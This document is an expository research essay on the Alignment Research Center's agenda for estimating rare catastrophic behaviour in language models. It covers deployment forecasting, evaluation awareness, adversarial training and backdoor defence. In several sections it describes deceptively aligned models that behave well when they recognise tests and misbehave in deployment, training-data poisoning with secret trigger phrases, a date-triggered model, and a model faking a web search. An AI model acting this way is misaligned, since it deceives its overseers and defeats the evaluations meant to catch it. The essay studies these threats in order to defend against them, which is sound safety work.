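In 2026 Christiano answered the objection by narrowing what can go unexplained. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC imagined that some logical facts might count as brute facts, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was alarming. If the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why the model's honesty needs one. ARC now holds that everything inside a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that only facts about an unknown data distribution may come from samples.

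For a model playing chess against a particular opponent, this commits ARC to an estimator that can work out, from the rules and both players' internals, that losing its queen makes the model, say, 96.2% less likely to win. The estimate should also be more accurate than one obtained by playing out a set of games. Christiano says that ARC couldn't excuse a failure here by blaming empirical regularities. He acknowledges that this makes the agenda more ambitious, but it also makes the agenda easier to refute.

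He also thinks most of the capacity allocation problem has gone away. ARC used to picture one explanation per question, so it had to decide which questions to explain. It now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that captures all the structure the network has learned. There are endless unstructured details beyond that, and the estimator handles them by computing for longer when a question depends on them. Deception would be part of the learned structure, so the explanation would have to cover it even if no one had marked it as important.

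The decision that remains is which facts about the data to learn. Christiano's rule is to prefer simpler ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. That the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it exactly means specifying the model. The hope is for a long list of simple facts from which one can calculate the model's performance. (Sometimes nothing simpler exists. If the data are the values of a function that somebody chose at random, the list of values is already the shortest description.)

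The gravity example is less of a problem under this rule, but it remains one. Apples and the Moon now belong to the data, where a preference for simple facts still favours one law over two observations. Christiano would learn the facts by the methods that trained the model, using a loss for predicting various intermediate quantities, and he expects this to capture at least whatever the model could have learned. That is plausible, because gradient descent already does fairly well at selecting what is worth learning from a given amount of data, but nobody has run the experiment. Christiano says the topic isn't ARC's main focus, and testing it could be quick once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. In *Returning to ARC* he counts separating the two kinds of learning among ARC's most ambitious goals, and gives about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before broadly superhuman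 AI makes ARC's work obsolete. Matolcsi had put the chance for the ambitious agenda at roughly zero, and replied to Christiano that he no longer followed the work closely enough to argue about it.

### Whether anyone optimised the data to mislead

Learning facts from samples seems to break the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s own rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defends the exception on the grounds that gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to make the model look good to people, quite possibly by fooling them, while nothing comparable has shaped the parameters of nature. Those parameters include how many people ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice, which can be learned only by counting. ARC thinks that counting is safe here, except in cases of data poisoning, where somebody plants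 examples in the training data to corrupt the model.

"Nature" is an odd word for text that people wrote, much of it to sell something, win an argument or deceive. These motives matter less than one might expect when counting how often each kind of text occurs. If 2% of product reviews are fake, about 2% of a random sample will be fake, because the intent to fool shoppers doesn't make a review harder to sample. The argument therefore holds despite ordinary human dishonesty, provided the explanation treats the text as something people write and not as a source of truths.

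Poisoning is different because the attacker can make the planted examples rare. Suppose one document in ten million pairs a secret phrase with harmful instructions. A training set of ten billion documents would contain a thousand of them, which may be enough for the model to learn the connection. Someone who studied a random million documents would probably see none, since the expected number is 0.1. An algorithm that followed the whole training run would come across all thousand and find a short, simple fact with no deeper cause, like the link between "Barack" and "Obama". Recording this fact as an empirical regularity would do no harm in itself, since an estimator that includes it can predict what the model does when it sees the phrase. The danger is missing the fact, or assuming that the phrase will stay as rare as it was in training.

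ARC's argument applies least well to text generated by other language models. Gradient descent shaped those models, so every reason for distrusting a model's samples applies to them as well. This hardly matters if the training data are a finite list, because one can inspect every item. But if the model that generated the text will keep producing more, as in reinforcement learning, fitting a distribution to its past outputs assumes that its unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour. A developer who has the generating model's weights can treat it as one more computation to explain, though it too usually learned from real data. For internet text from someone else's model, the developer may have no weights to analyse.

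Text of this kind also weakens the case for preferring simple facts. Christiano's example of an absurdly complicated hypothesis is a data source that samples at random and resamples whenever the model $M$ would misbehave, and he reasonably says that no sensible learner would adopt it. But developers do something similar when they have a model write several answers and train on the ones that a second model approves. An exact description of those data includes the whole second model. A search for simple facts might produce "the answers are helpful and harmless", which leaves out any bad answers that the second model approves. It is better to treat the second model as part of the computation, which developers can do if they have its weights.

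### Fitting the distribution before averaging

If the data are as innocent as ARC assumes, the task is to estimate the average of a function $f$ over $D$, given $T$ samples and a prior (an assumption about which distributions $D$ might be). One prior ARC mentions is a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance. Another is the output of a diffusion model (a network that turns Gaussian noise into structured data) with known depth and random parameters. ARC proposes using the samples only to infer the distribution's parameters, then calculating the average of $f$ mechanistically.

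The simplest case has one unknown. Let $x$ come from $\mathcal{N}(m,1)$ with $m$ unknown, and let the target be the average of $f(x)=x^2$, which is $m^2+1$. To fit the distribution first, take the sample mean $\bar{x}$ as the estimate of $m$ and report $\bar{x}^2+1$. If $\bar{x}$ misses $m$ by $\delta$, the report misses the target by $2m\delta+\delta^2$. Since $\delta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/T$, the expected squared error is

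$$\frac{4m^2}{T}+\frac{3}{T^2}.$$

The alternative is to square each sample and average the squares. Its expected squared error is the variance of $x^2$ divided by $T$, or

$$\frac{2+4m^2}{T}.$$

At $m=1$ and large $T$, this is $4/T$, compared with $6/T$ for averaging, so averaging needs 50% more samples for the same accuracy. The advantage depends heavily on $m$, as the expected squared errors for 100 samples show.

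| True mean $m$ | Fitting $m$ first | Averaging $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0403 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.3603 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 4.0003 | 4.02 |

The advantage can be very large for rare events. Let $f$ be 1 when $x$ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, with $m=0$, so the true average is about $2.9\times10^{-7}$. With 10,000 samples, counting would almost certainly find no samples above 5. Fitting the mean first gives an estimate that is typically within about 5% of the true average, even though none of the samples came near 5.

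All of this extra accuracy comes from the prior, which in the $x^2$ example is the knowledge that the variance is 1. If we also have to fit the variance to the samples, the usual estimate becomes $\bar{x}^2+s^2$, where $s^2$ is the average squared distance of the samples from $\bar{x}$. This equals the average of the squared samples, so the two methods give the same number.

A wrong prior causes an error that more samples don't remove. Suppose the true mean is 1 and the true variance is 1.1, but the method still assumes a variance of 1. The target is now 2.1, but the fitted estimate settles at 2 as the samples accumulate. Its squared error never falls much below 0.01, whereas the error from averaging keeps shrinking. Fitting first is more accurate with fewer than about 260 samples. Beyond that, averaging is more accurate, and its advantage grows with every further sample.

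Fitting the variance too would fix this mistake, but not the error from assuming the wrong shape. Suppose the data come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best-fitting Gaussian is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, under which the chance of exceeding 5 is again $2.9\times10^{-7}$. The true chance is about $4.2\times10^{-4}$, nearly 1,500 times higher. Among 10,000 samples, about four would exceed 5, so counting them would give a rough but sensible estimate, while the fitted Gaussian would stay wrong however many samples were used.

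With a single variable, anyone who plotted the samples would notice the heavy tails. Text can't be plotted this way, and there is no agreed family of distributions to fit to it. A richer family, such as the diffusion models of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is less likely to exclude the true distribution, but it has more parameters to infer from the same samples, which removes some of the advantage of fitting first. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, which it now regards as a series of bounded technical questions that it has not yet addressed.

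## Taking deployment traffic as the distribution

A deployed model can do harm only on the inputs it receives. If it will handle $n$ requests from a distribution $D$, the expected number of catastrophes is

$$n \times \Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1].$$

Multiplying the failure rate on $D$ by next year's number of requests forecasts next year's failures only if $D$ is the deployment traffic. If $D$ is the training data, the result is the number of failures expected if those requests were drawn from the training data, which a developer doesn't need to know when deciding on a release.

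### Why nobody can write the distribution down

Before release, the developer has only past traffic as a guide, and usage changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the time of year among the causes. In their ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between that model and the next. (OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.)

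An agent's input includes more than the user's request. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and it reads every file, error message and search result they return, as well as anything another agent sends it. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random dictionary words, to end a long answer with a threat to kill the user. He thinks nobody could reliably estimate this from the model alone, even if ChatGPT couldn't search Google while writing.

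The model also changes its own traffic, an effect called performative prediction. If a new model refuses a question that the old one answered, some users will reword the question and try again, so the new model receives wordings that the old one did not receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may take a model into new settings because of what it can do. Each model $M$ therefore has its own distribution $D(M)$, which the developer can observe only by deploying $M$. Retraining the model to fix its failures changes the distribution again.

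### Three properties in one prompt

Matolcsi gives an example of how much the rate of catastrophic behavior can depend on the traffic. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. The developer can run only 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in two of them. If the properties are independent, all three occur together at a rate of $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the rate is $2\times10^{-4}$. If the model gets a billion queries a day, the first rate gives 0.008 catastrophes a day, or about one every four months, and the second gives 200,000 a day.

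A perfect correlation would be easy to spot, because the same two prompts would have all three properties and the developer would see two catastrophes. Weaker correlations are harder to notice.

| Share of prompts with one property that have all three | Rate of catastrophe | Expected in 10,000 samples | Expected in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million (independence) | $8\times10^{-12}$ | 0.00000008 | 0.008 |
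| 1 in 1,000 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.002 | 200 |
| 1 in 20 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| All | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 2 | 200,000 |

If the share is 1 in 20, the developer's samples have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, even though the model will cause 10,000 a day.

The explanation may describe perfectly what the model does when a prompt has all three properties, but how often that happens depends on who writes the prompts. Perhaps angry people tend to write prompts with all three, or perhaps people who lie take care to be polite. Such a correlation is a fact about the world, and studying the weights can reveal it only if the model happens to have learned it.

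More data would help somewhat. The limit of 10,000 comes from the resources needed to run the model and the catastrophe detector, and reading logged prompts takes far fewer. If a small classifier could recognise the three properties, the developer could scan a hundred million old prompts and find about a thousand with all three, at a rate of $10^{-5}$. But Matolcsi expects the real properties to be internal features of the network without convenient human names, so such a classifier might not exist. Even if it did, the count would describe only past traffic.

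### Knowing as much as the model knows

Matolcsi reports that ARC gives the same reply here as it does for tools, which is that one can't hope to do better than the model itself. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, that correlation is somewhere in its weights and the explanation should include it. Otherwise, the estimate doesn't need it.

This standard makes sense for the danger that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries about most, a deceptively aligned model that behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. Such a model needs some information about when it will be able to cause that harm. If it has information that it will meet a particular input on which it would act, ARC wants the estimate to include that information. Catastrophic actions are complex, so ARC expects a model that sometimes deliberately takes them to have a far higher rate of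 catastrophe than one that never does. A rough estimate could therefore distinguish the two without giving the rate at which a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident.

ARC uses an example to show why the standard might be achievable. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula with 100 clauses, each an OR of three different variables or their negations. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so if we treat the clauses as independent, the estimated probability of catastrophe is $(7/8)^{100}$, or about $1.6\times10^{-6}$. Even approximating the true probability is probably infeasible in general, but for formulas chosen at random this estimate is right on average. If training favoured a formula that many inputs satisfy, the estimate is too low. In that case, training used some information to choose the formula, and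 ARC hopes that an explanation built alongside training could include the same information in the estimate.

Matolcsi finds the standard reasonable but doubts that estimates held to it would be of much practical use. A chatbot might turn hostile when certain prompts provoke it, and he expects that in most cases the model contains no information about how often that will happen. An estimator could then have all the model's information and still be wrong by a factor of 25 million, the ratio between the first and last rows of the table.

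Matolcsi also thinks the standard is unclear. People at ARC sometimes talked about what gradient descent "knows", by which they seem to have meant probabilities that training builds into the weights without the model reasoning about them. He spent his time at ARC trying to understand this idea and says he still can't explain it. A clearer version would be to extract a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal to act is. That requires reading a single belief from the model while it is planning, like finding out what colour it thinks a ball is. This is ARC's older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows, and Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking distributions through the network would help with it.

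His objection about ordinary failures seems right, and ARC concedes most of it in its reply. Knowing as much as the model does might be enough to detect that it is waiting for an opportunity, but forecasting the number of accidents per day also requires data about the traffic.

### Extrapolating from a sample of queries

Because a model's answers are partly random, a forecast has to cover both the queries and the answers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to query $x$. The overall failure rate is then

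$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)].$$

ARC's experiments on language models switched off the randomness in the answers, so every $p(x)$ was 0 or 1. Jacob Hilton of ARC says in *Low probability estimation* that this makes little difference, since one can treat the model's random choices as extra bits of input. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a large deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues mainly measure the randomness in the answers by estimating $p(x)$ for one query at a time.

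Jones and colleagues take advantage of the fact that $p(x)$ shows how close a query came to causing harm. A query with $p(x)=1\%$ will usually get a harmless answer, but it is more worrying than one with $p(x)=10^{-9}$. Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p(x)$ that one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they find that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-b}$$

for some positive constants $b$ and $c$. They fit the constants to the ten most dangerous queries in the sample and extend the curve. Suppose that one query in a hundred exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in a thousand exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. For one query in 100,000 it is about 1.78, so the forecast is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

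They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance, and they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest $p(x)$ among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the sampled queries. To save compute, most of the tests took $p(x)$ to be the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

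The method assumes that the sample and the deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. Their queries all came from one model following similar instructions, so they were probably much more alike than real queries are. If one real query in a million comes from a new kind of user, a sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain none of these queries, and a curve fitted to the sample's ten most dangerous queries won't account for them. The results are good evidence that the method can forecast the effect of more queries of the same kind.

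### Asking the same question ten thousand times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Testing each request once therefore misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

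To avoid sampling so many answers, they use importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the second distribution. They make this version by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that pushes it towards harmful answers. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. Importance sampling needs exact probabilities. Both models provide these for their answers, but nobody has them for the queries people send.

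Their most important result for deployment is that ordinary rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about $10^{-6}$ for the original and 0.19 for the worst rewording. If users rephrase after a refusal, the traffic could therefore become considerably more dangerous, even if no user knows anything about attacking models.

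Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen queries. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of queries have $p(x)\le\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has $p(x)>\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so the same requests appear in both parts and the test mostly covers new wordings of familiar requests. They suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts as future work.

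### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use real traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They cut off a conversation with an older model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates are the forecast. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The data covered only part of the traffic because it left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

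For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. Across this model and two earlier ones, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because rates that differ widely between kinds of misbehaviour produce a high correlation even when individual forecasts are several times too high or too low. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the model before it, but it beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

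The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When the researchers isolated the effect of using conversations from the older model, the largest error was about a factor of 2.5. This is some of the best available evidence that traffic changes slowly enough for older conversations to be useful, at least between similar models a few months apart. The researchers warn against assuming the same after a large change in what a model can do.

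Tools are harder to replay, because a new model can't be allowed to send real emails or delete real files during a test. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. When the imitating model had only basic information, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

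Outside researchers usually can't get private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider using public conversations instead. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public data are a usable substitute for estimating common failures in chat, but nobody has shown this for agents.

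### When the model can tell a test from real use

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 on agent tasks.

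Information about whether an input is a test is also present inside the models when nobody asks for it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate tests from real use using a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined. Neither result proves that a model acts on the difference, but OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

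Standard tests are especially easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each standard test suite as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are encouraging, but the simulations continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies would come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seems depends partly on which model wrote it, even after as many as the last nine messages are replaced. The effect may be weaker if the older model comes from the same company, which is the source they recommend.

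Recognition matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. If such a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will fail 1% of the tests and behave badly in 95% of the real conversations. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. Tests can also overstate bad behaviour, since a model might behave worse when it notices that its actions have no real consequences.

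A difference between the tests and the traffic is much less dangerous if the model can't detect it. Suppose homework questions make up 40% of the tests but 20% of the traffic, and nothing about a homework question shows which set it came from. The model has to treat the question the same way in both. The developer can measure the failure rates on homework and on everything else, then weight them 20% and 80% to match the traffic. This correction is impossible if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because the tests contain no examples of how it behaves in deployment.

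The gap between the failure rates on simulated and real traffic can't be larger than the model's ability to tell the two apart, because failing more often on one is a way of distinguishing them. But a small gap can still hide rare failures. If a model could identify only one real conversation in 100,000 with certainty, it could behave badly only in those. Simulated and real traffic would look almost identical on average, but at a billion conversations a day there would still be 10,000 failures.

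*Low probability estimation* describes a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves perfectly until it finds them. Replaying today's traffic would never trigger the change in behavior. Newspaper articles with altered dates might not trigger it either, because a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. ARC hopes to find the mechanism that checks the date without producing an input that triggers it.

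Even a test set that matches the traffic perfectly can be too small. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model usually spends much longer in deployment than in training, so a catastrophic action that occurs at random, with a constant but very low probability, could appear for the first time in deployment.

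## Letting an adversary choose the inputs or the distribution

If a claim about a model held for every input, the developer would not need to predict which inputs the model will receive. Researchers often state such claims as a game against an adversary who tries to make them false. (Russell Impagliazzo describes a similar game in complexity theory, between a problem-setter and a solver.) The adversary might choose one input, choose a distribution, or alter the model so that it misbehaves on a randomly drawn trigger. What an average-case explanation can still guarantee depends on which of these the adversary can do.

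### Choosing one input

An adversary who may choose any distribution can put all the probability on one input $a$. The average then has a single term, $C(M(a))$, which is 1 if $a$ leads to a catastrophe. No average can exceed the largest value in it, so for a finite set of inputs

$$\max_D\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))] = \max_x\, C(M(x)).$$

Suppose a model has one catastrophic input among $10^{100}$. Its failure rate is $10^{-100}$ if all inputs are equally likely, and 1 if the adversary picks that input every time. Claiming that the failure rate stays below 1% under every distribution is therefore the same as claiming that no catastrophic input exists. To support that claim, an explanation would have to rule out all hidden structure, which is why ARC gave up on proofs.

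Tests of circuits show how much less accurate an explanation can be on the worst inputs than on average. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that researchers believe carries out some task. To test one, they run the network on an input but replace the outputs of the components outside the circuit with their outputs on a different input. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the network's predictions should hardly change. Most earlier tests reported only the average change, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the largest changes.

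They took three published circuits from small language models. One identifies who receives an object in a sentence about two people, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs. They measured the change in the predictions by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

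| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

A circuit can diverge widely from the full model and still have the same top prediction, as the circuit for predicting years did on all ten of its worst pairs. The circuit for predicting recipients did much worse. When Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball, the full model's top prediction is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside this circuit become active when the object is romantic. That can't be the whole explanation, because only six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball.

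The means are high partly because any input could be paired with any replacement. The original tests used more similar pairs, such as two sentences with the same place and object. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did the same, the average match improved, but the worst pairs for the recipient and Python circuits were about 15 and 10 standard deviations above the mean. Their adversary was fairly weak, since it could only pick the worst of a million random pairs built from fixed templates. They prove that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but this bound doesn't limit behaviour on the remaining 1% of inputs.

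Later work supports their concern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that an average score can hide failures on individual inputs. An average score can mislead even without an adversary. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automatic circuit-finding methods. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on held-out inputs in 13% to 24% of pairs. For one method, the figure rose from 24% to 46% when the test replaced the outputs of other components with their averages.

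Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, test circuits by proof instead of sampling. They give the circuit and the full network the same input, and a verification program checks whether the outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in a small neighbourhood of some known images. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling passed. The circuits found with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one for the CIFAR-10 images took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. The guarantee covers the worst case, but only for small vision networks and slight changes to known images, which leaves an adversary far less freedom than being able to write any prompt.

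### Choosing a distribution from a family

Between a single fixed distribution and every possible one, we can let the adversary choose from a family $\mathcal{D}$. A claim that the failure rate is at most $\tau$ must then hold for each member:

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))] \le \tau.$$

Suppose a model fails on 1% of homework questions and 4% of coding tasks, and the adversary may choose any mixture of the two but can't change the inputs within each group. The worst choice is all coding, so the failure rate is at most 4% whatever the mixture. The developer doesn't need to forecast how many users will ask about homework. But the model may still fail every time on a particular coding task, and the 4% bound doesn't cover a new kind of user whose coding tasks are unlike the old ones.

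Distributionally robust optimization is an established way to train a model against the worst member of such a family. It usually estimates the loss from examples, and the family usually contains mixtures of known groups or distributions close to the training data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related problem in circuit search, where swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit found. Its method looks for circuits with guarantees against changes in the dataset.

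The Alignment Research Center proposes a training scheme of the same general form. One optimizer adjusts $D$ to raise the expected catastrophe score, while another adjusts the model $M$ to lower it:

$$\min_M \max_{D\in\mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

The scheme differs from ordinary distributionally robust optimization in how it would calculate the average and how broad the family $\mathcal{D}$ must be. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of the average because catastrophes may be far too rare to appear in samples. It also wants $\mathcal{D}$ to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, because a model's trigger might be something nobody can yet compute. ARC would eventually add mechanistic anomaly detection as a second function $A$, which returns 1 for the outputs it flags. Both optimizers would then optimize the average of $\max\{C, A\}$.

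In ordinary adversarial training, a red team looks for inputs that make the model act catastrophically, and the model is then trained until it handles those inputs safely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives several reasons why this may not be enough. Users may stumble on inputs that the red team never considered, or search for them with more resources than the red team had. A model may also avoid acting catastrophically whenever its inputs suggest that it is in training. Under an earlier proposal, relaxed adversarial training, the adversary could describe a kind of situation in which the model would misbehave, even if it could not produce an example. ARC expects its estimation methods to make this possible, with a distribution as the description.

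#### When no bad input can be found

If the red team can find a catastrophic input, a distribution adds little, because the red team's best choice is to put all the probability on that input. Distributions become useful when nobody can find such an input. ARC gives the example of a detector that fires only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a different feature of the model controls each direction, and the features are active independently, each on one input in a hundred, the estimated rate of catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

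Suppose the attacker changes $D$ so that each feature is active on one input in fifty. If the features are still independent, the estimate rises to about $10^{-34}$, a millionfold increase. A billion samples from either distribution would almost certainly contain no catastrophe, so the attacker could not detect this increase by sampling. The attacker can see it in the estimate, though, and continue in the same direction. If each feature is eventually active half the time, the rate is about one in a million. The model's optimizer can likewise use the estimate to lower the rate, by weakening the features or the link between them and the catastrophic output.

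The same reasoning applies to a deceptive model that recognises adversarial training almost perfectly. If it makes a mistake on one red-team input in a trillion, a million attempts will almost certainly miss the mistake, but an accurate estimate of its probability over the red team's distribution could reveal it.

These benefits require a distribution broader than a finite list of inputs, because the rate on such a list is zero unless it already contains a catastrophic input. The simplest alternative is a Gaussian. The attacker chooses its mean and covariance to maximise the estimate, and the developer trains the model to minimise it.

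The estimator must also allow for catastrophic inputs that may not exist. ARC credits its researcher Eric Neyman with the example of a random function on $N$ possible inputs. With probability 1/2, the function returns 0 on every input. Otherwise, it returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest, and nobody can feasibly tell which kind of function they have. A sensible estimate of its average is $1/(2N)$. But an estimator that must always give the exact average over some set of real inputs can return a positive number only when it has identified that the function returns 1 somewhere, so it must usually return 0. ARC therefore wants estimators that can give weight to possibilities they haven't shown to be consistent. Training against their estimates could make the model safer without anyone finding out whether it had a bad input.

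#### Objections to the scheme

In *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi calls training against distributions promising. The training could be useful even if the estimates did not accurately forecast real failures, and he thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be worthwhile. He is more sceptical of ARC's ambitious version, mainly because he doubts that anyone can reliably estimate such small probabilities.

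Matolcsi also doubts that an attacker could construct the right distributions. It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and harder still to predict that the model might misbehave on it when nobody can point to an input on which it would. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two rough ideas for doing this. The developer could add noise to the training data, which makes the distribution broader and more likely to include a catastrophic input. With enough noise, every input becomes possible, but nearly all of them are unrealistic. Alternatively, the red team could have other AI systems modify training inputs or write new ones. A procedure that turns random noise into inputs defines a distribution $D$ even if nobody can write down the probability of each input, which answers part of Matolcsi's objection. But an estimator would then have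 to analyse the system that writes the inputs as well as the model, and ARC acknowledges that a red team may be unable to produce the one input that would trigger a deceptive model's misbehaviour.

Matolcsi's other objection is that training against a faulty estimate can lower the estimate without removing the danger. An example from Thomas Read, which ARC uses to criticise its own layer-by-layer methods, shows how this might happen. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and predicts that they agree half the time. If a catastrophe required 20 such checks to succeed, the method would underestimate its probability by a factor of about a million. Training that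 rewards low estimates could therefore add redundant checks instead of removing the harmful behaviour.

The attacker's optimizer, by contrast, searches for distributions with high estimates, so it will tend to find those on which the estimator is too pessimistic. This could waste training on dangers that don't exist, but that seems less serious than teaching the model to look safe.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best answer is its plan to build the explanation during training. Suppose a training algorithm tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose failure rate is much higher than its structure suggests. ARC argues that an algorithm following this search could record that the weights came from an unlucky selection, and the estimator could use that record even though it couldn't verify it from the weights.

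Even the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle would not automatically cover the attacker's distribution. It bounds only an average error, so if the context $c$ describes the distribution, an attacker can search for the contexts where the estimate is worst. One possible solution is to treat the parameters of the attacker's distribution as part of $\theta$, so that the explanation follows the training of both the model and the attacker. The principle, if it is true, would then cover those parameters too. But nobody has such an estimator for trained networks of realistic size, so this does not yet resolve the objection.

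### Planting a behaviour with a random trigger

An adversary might also tamper with the model by inserting a backdoor, a change that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They let the defender see a specific input because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the model.

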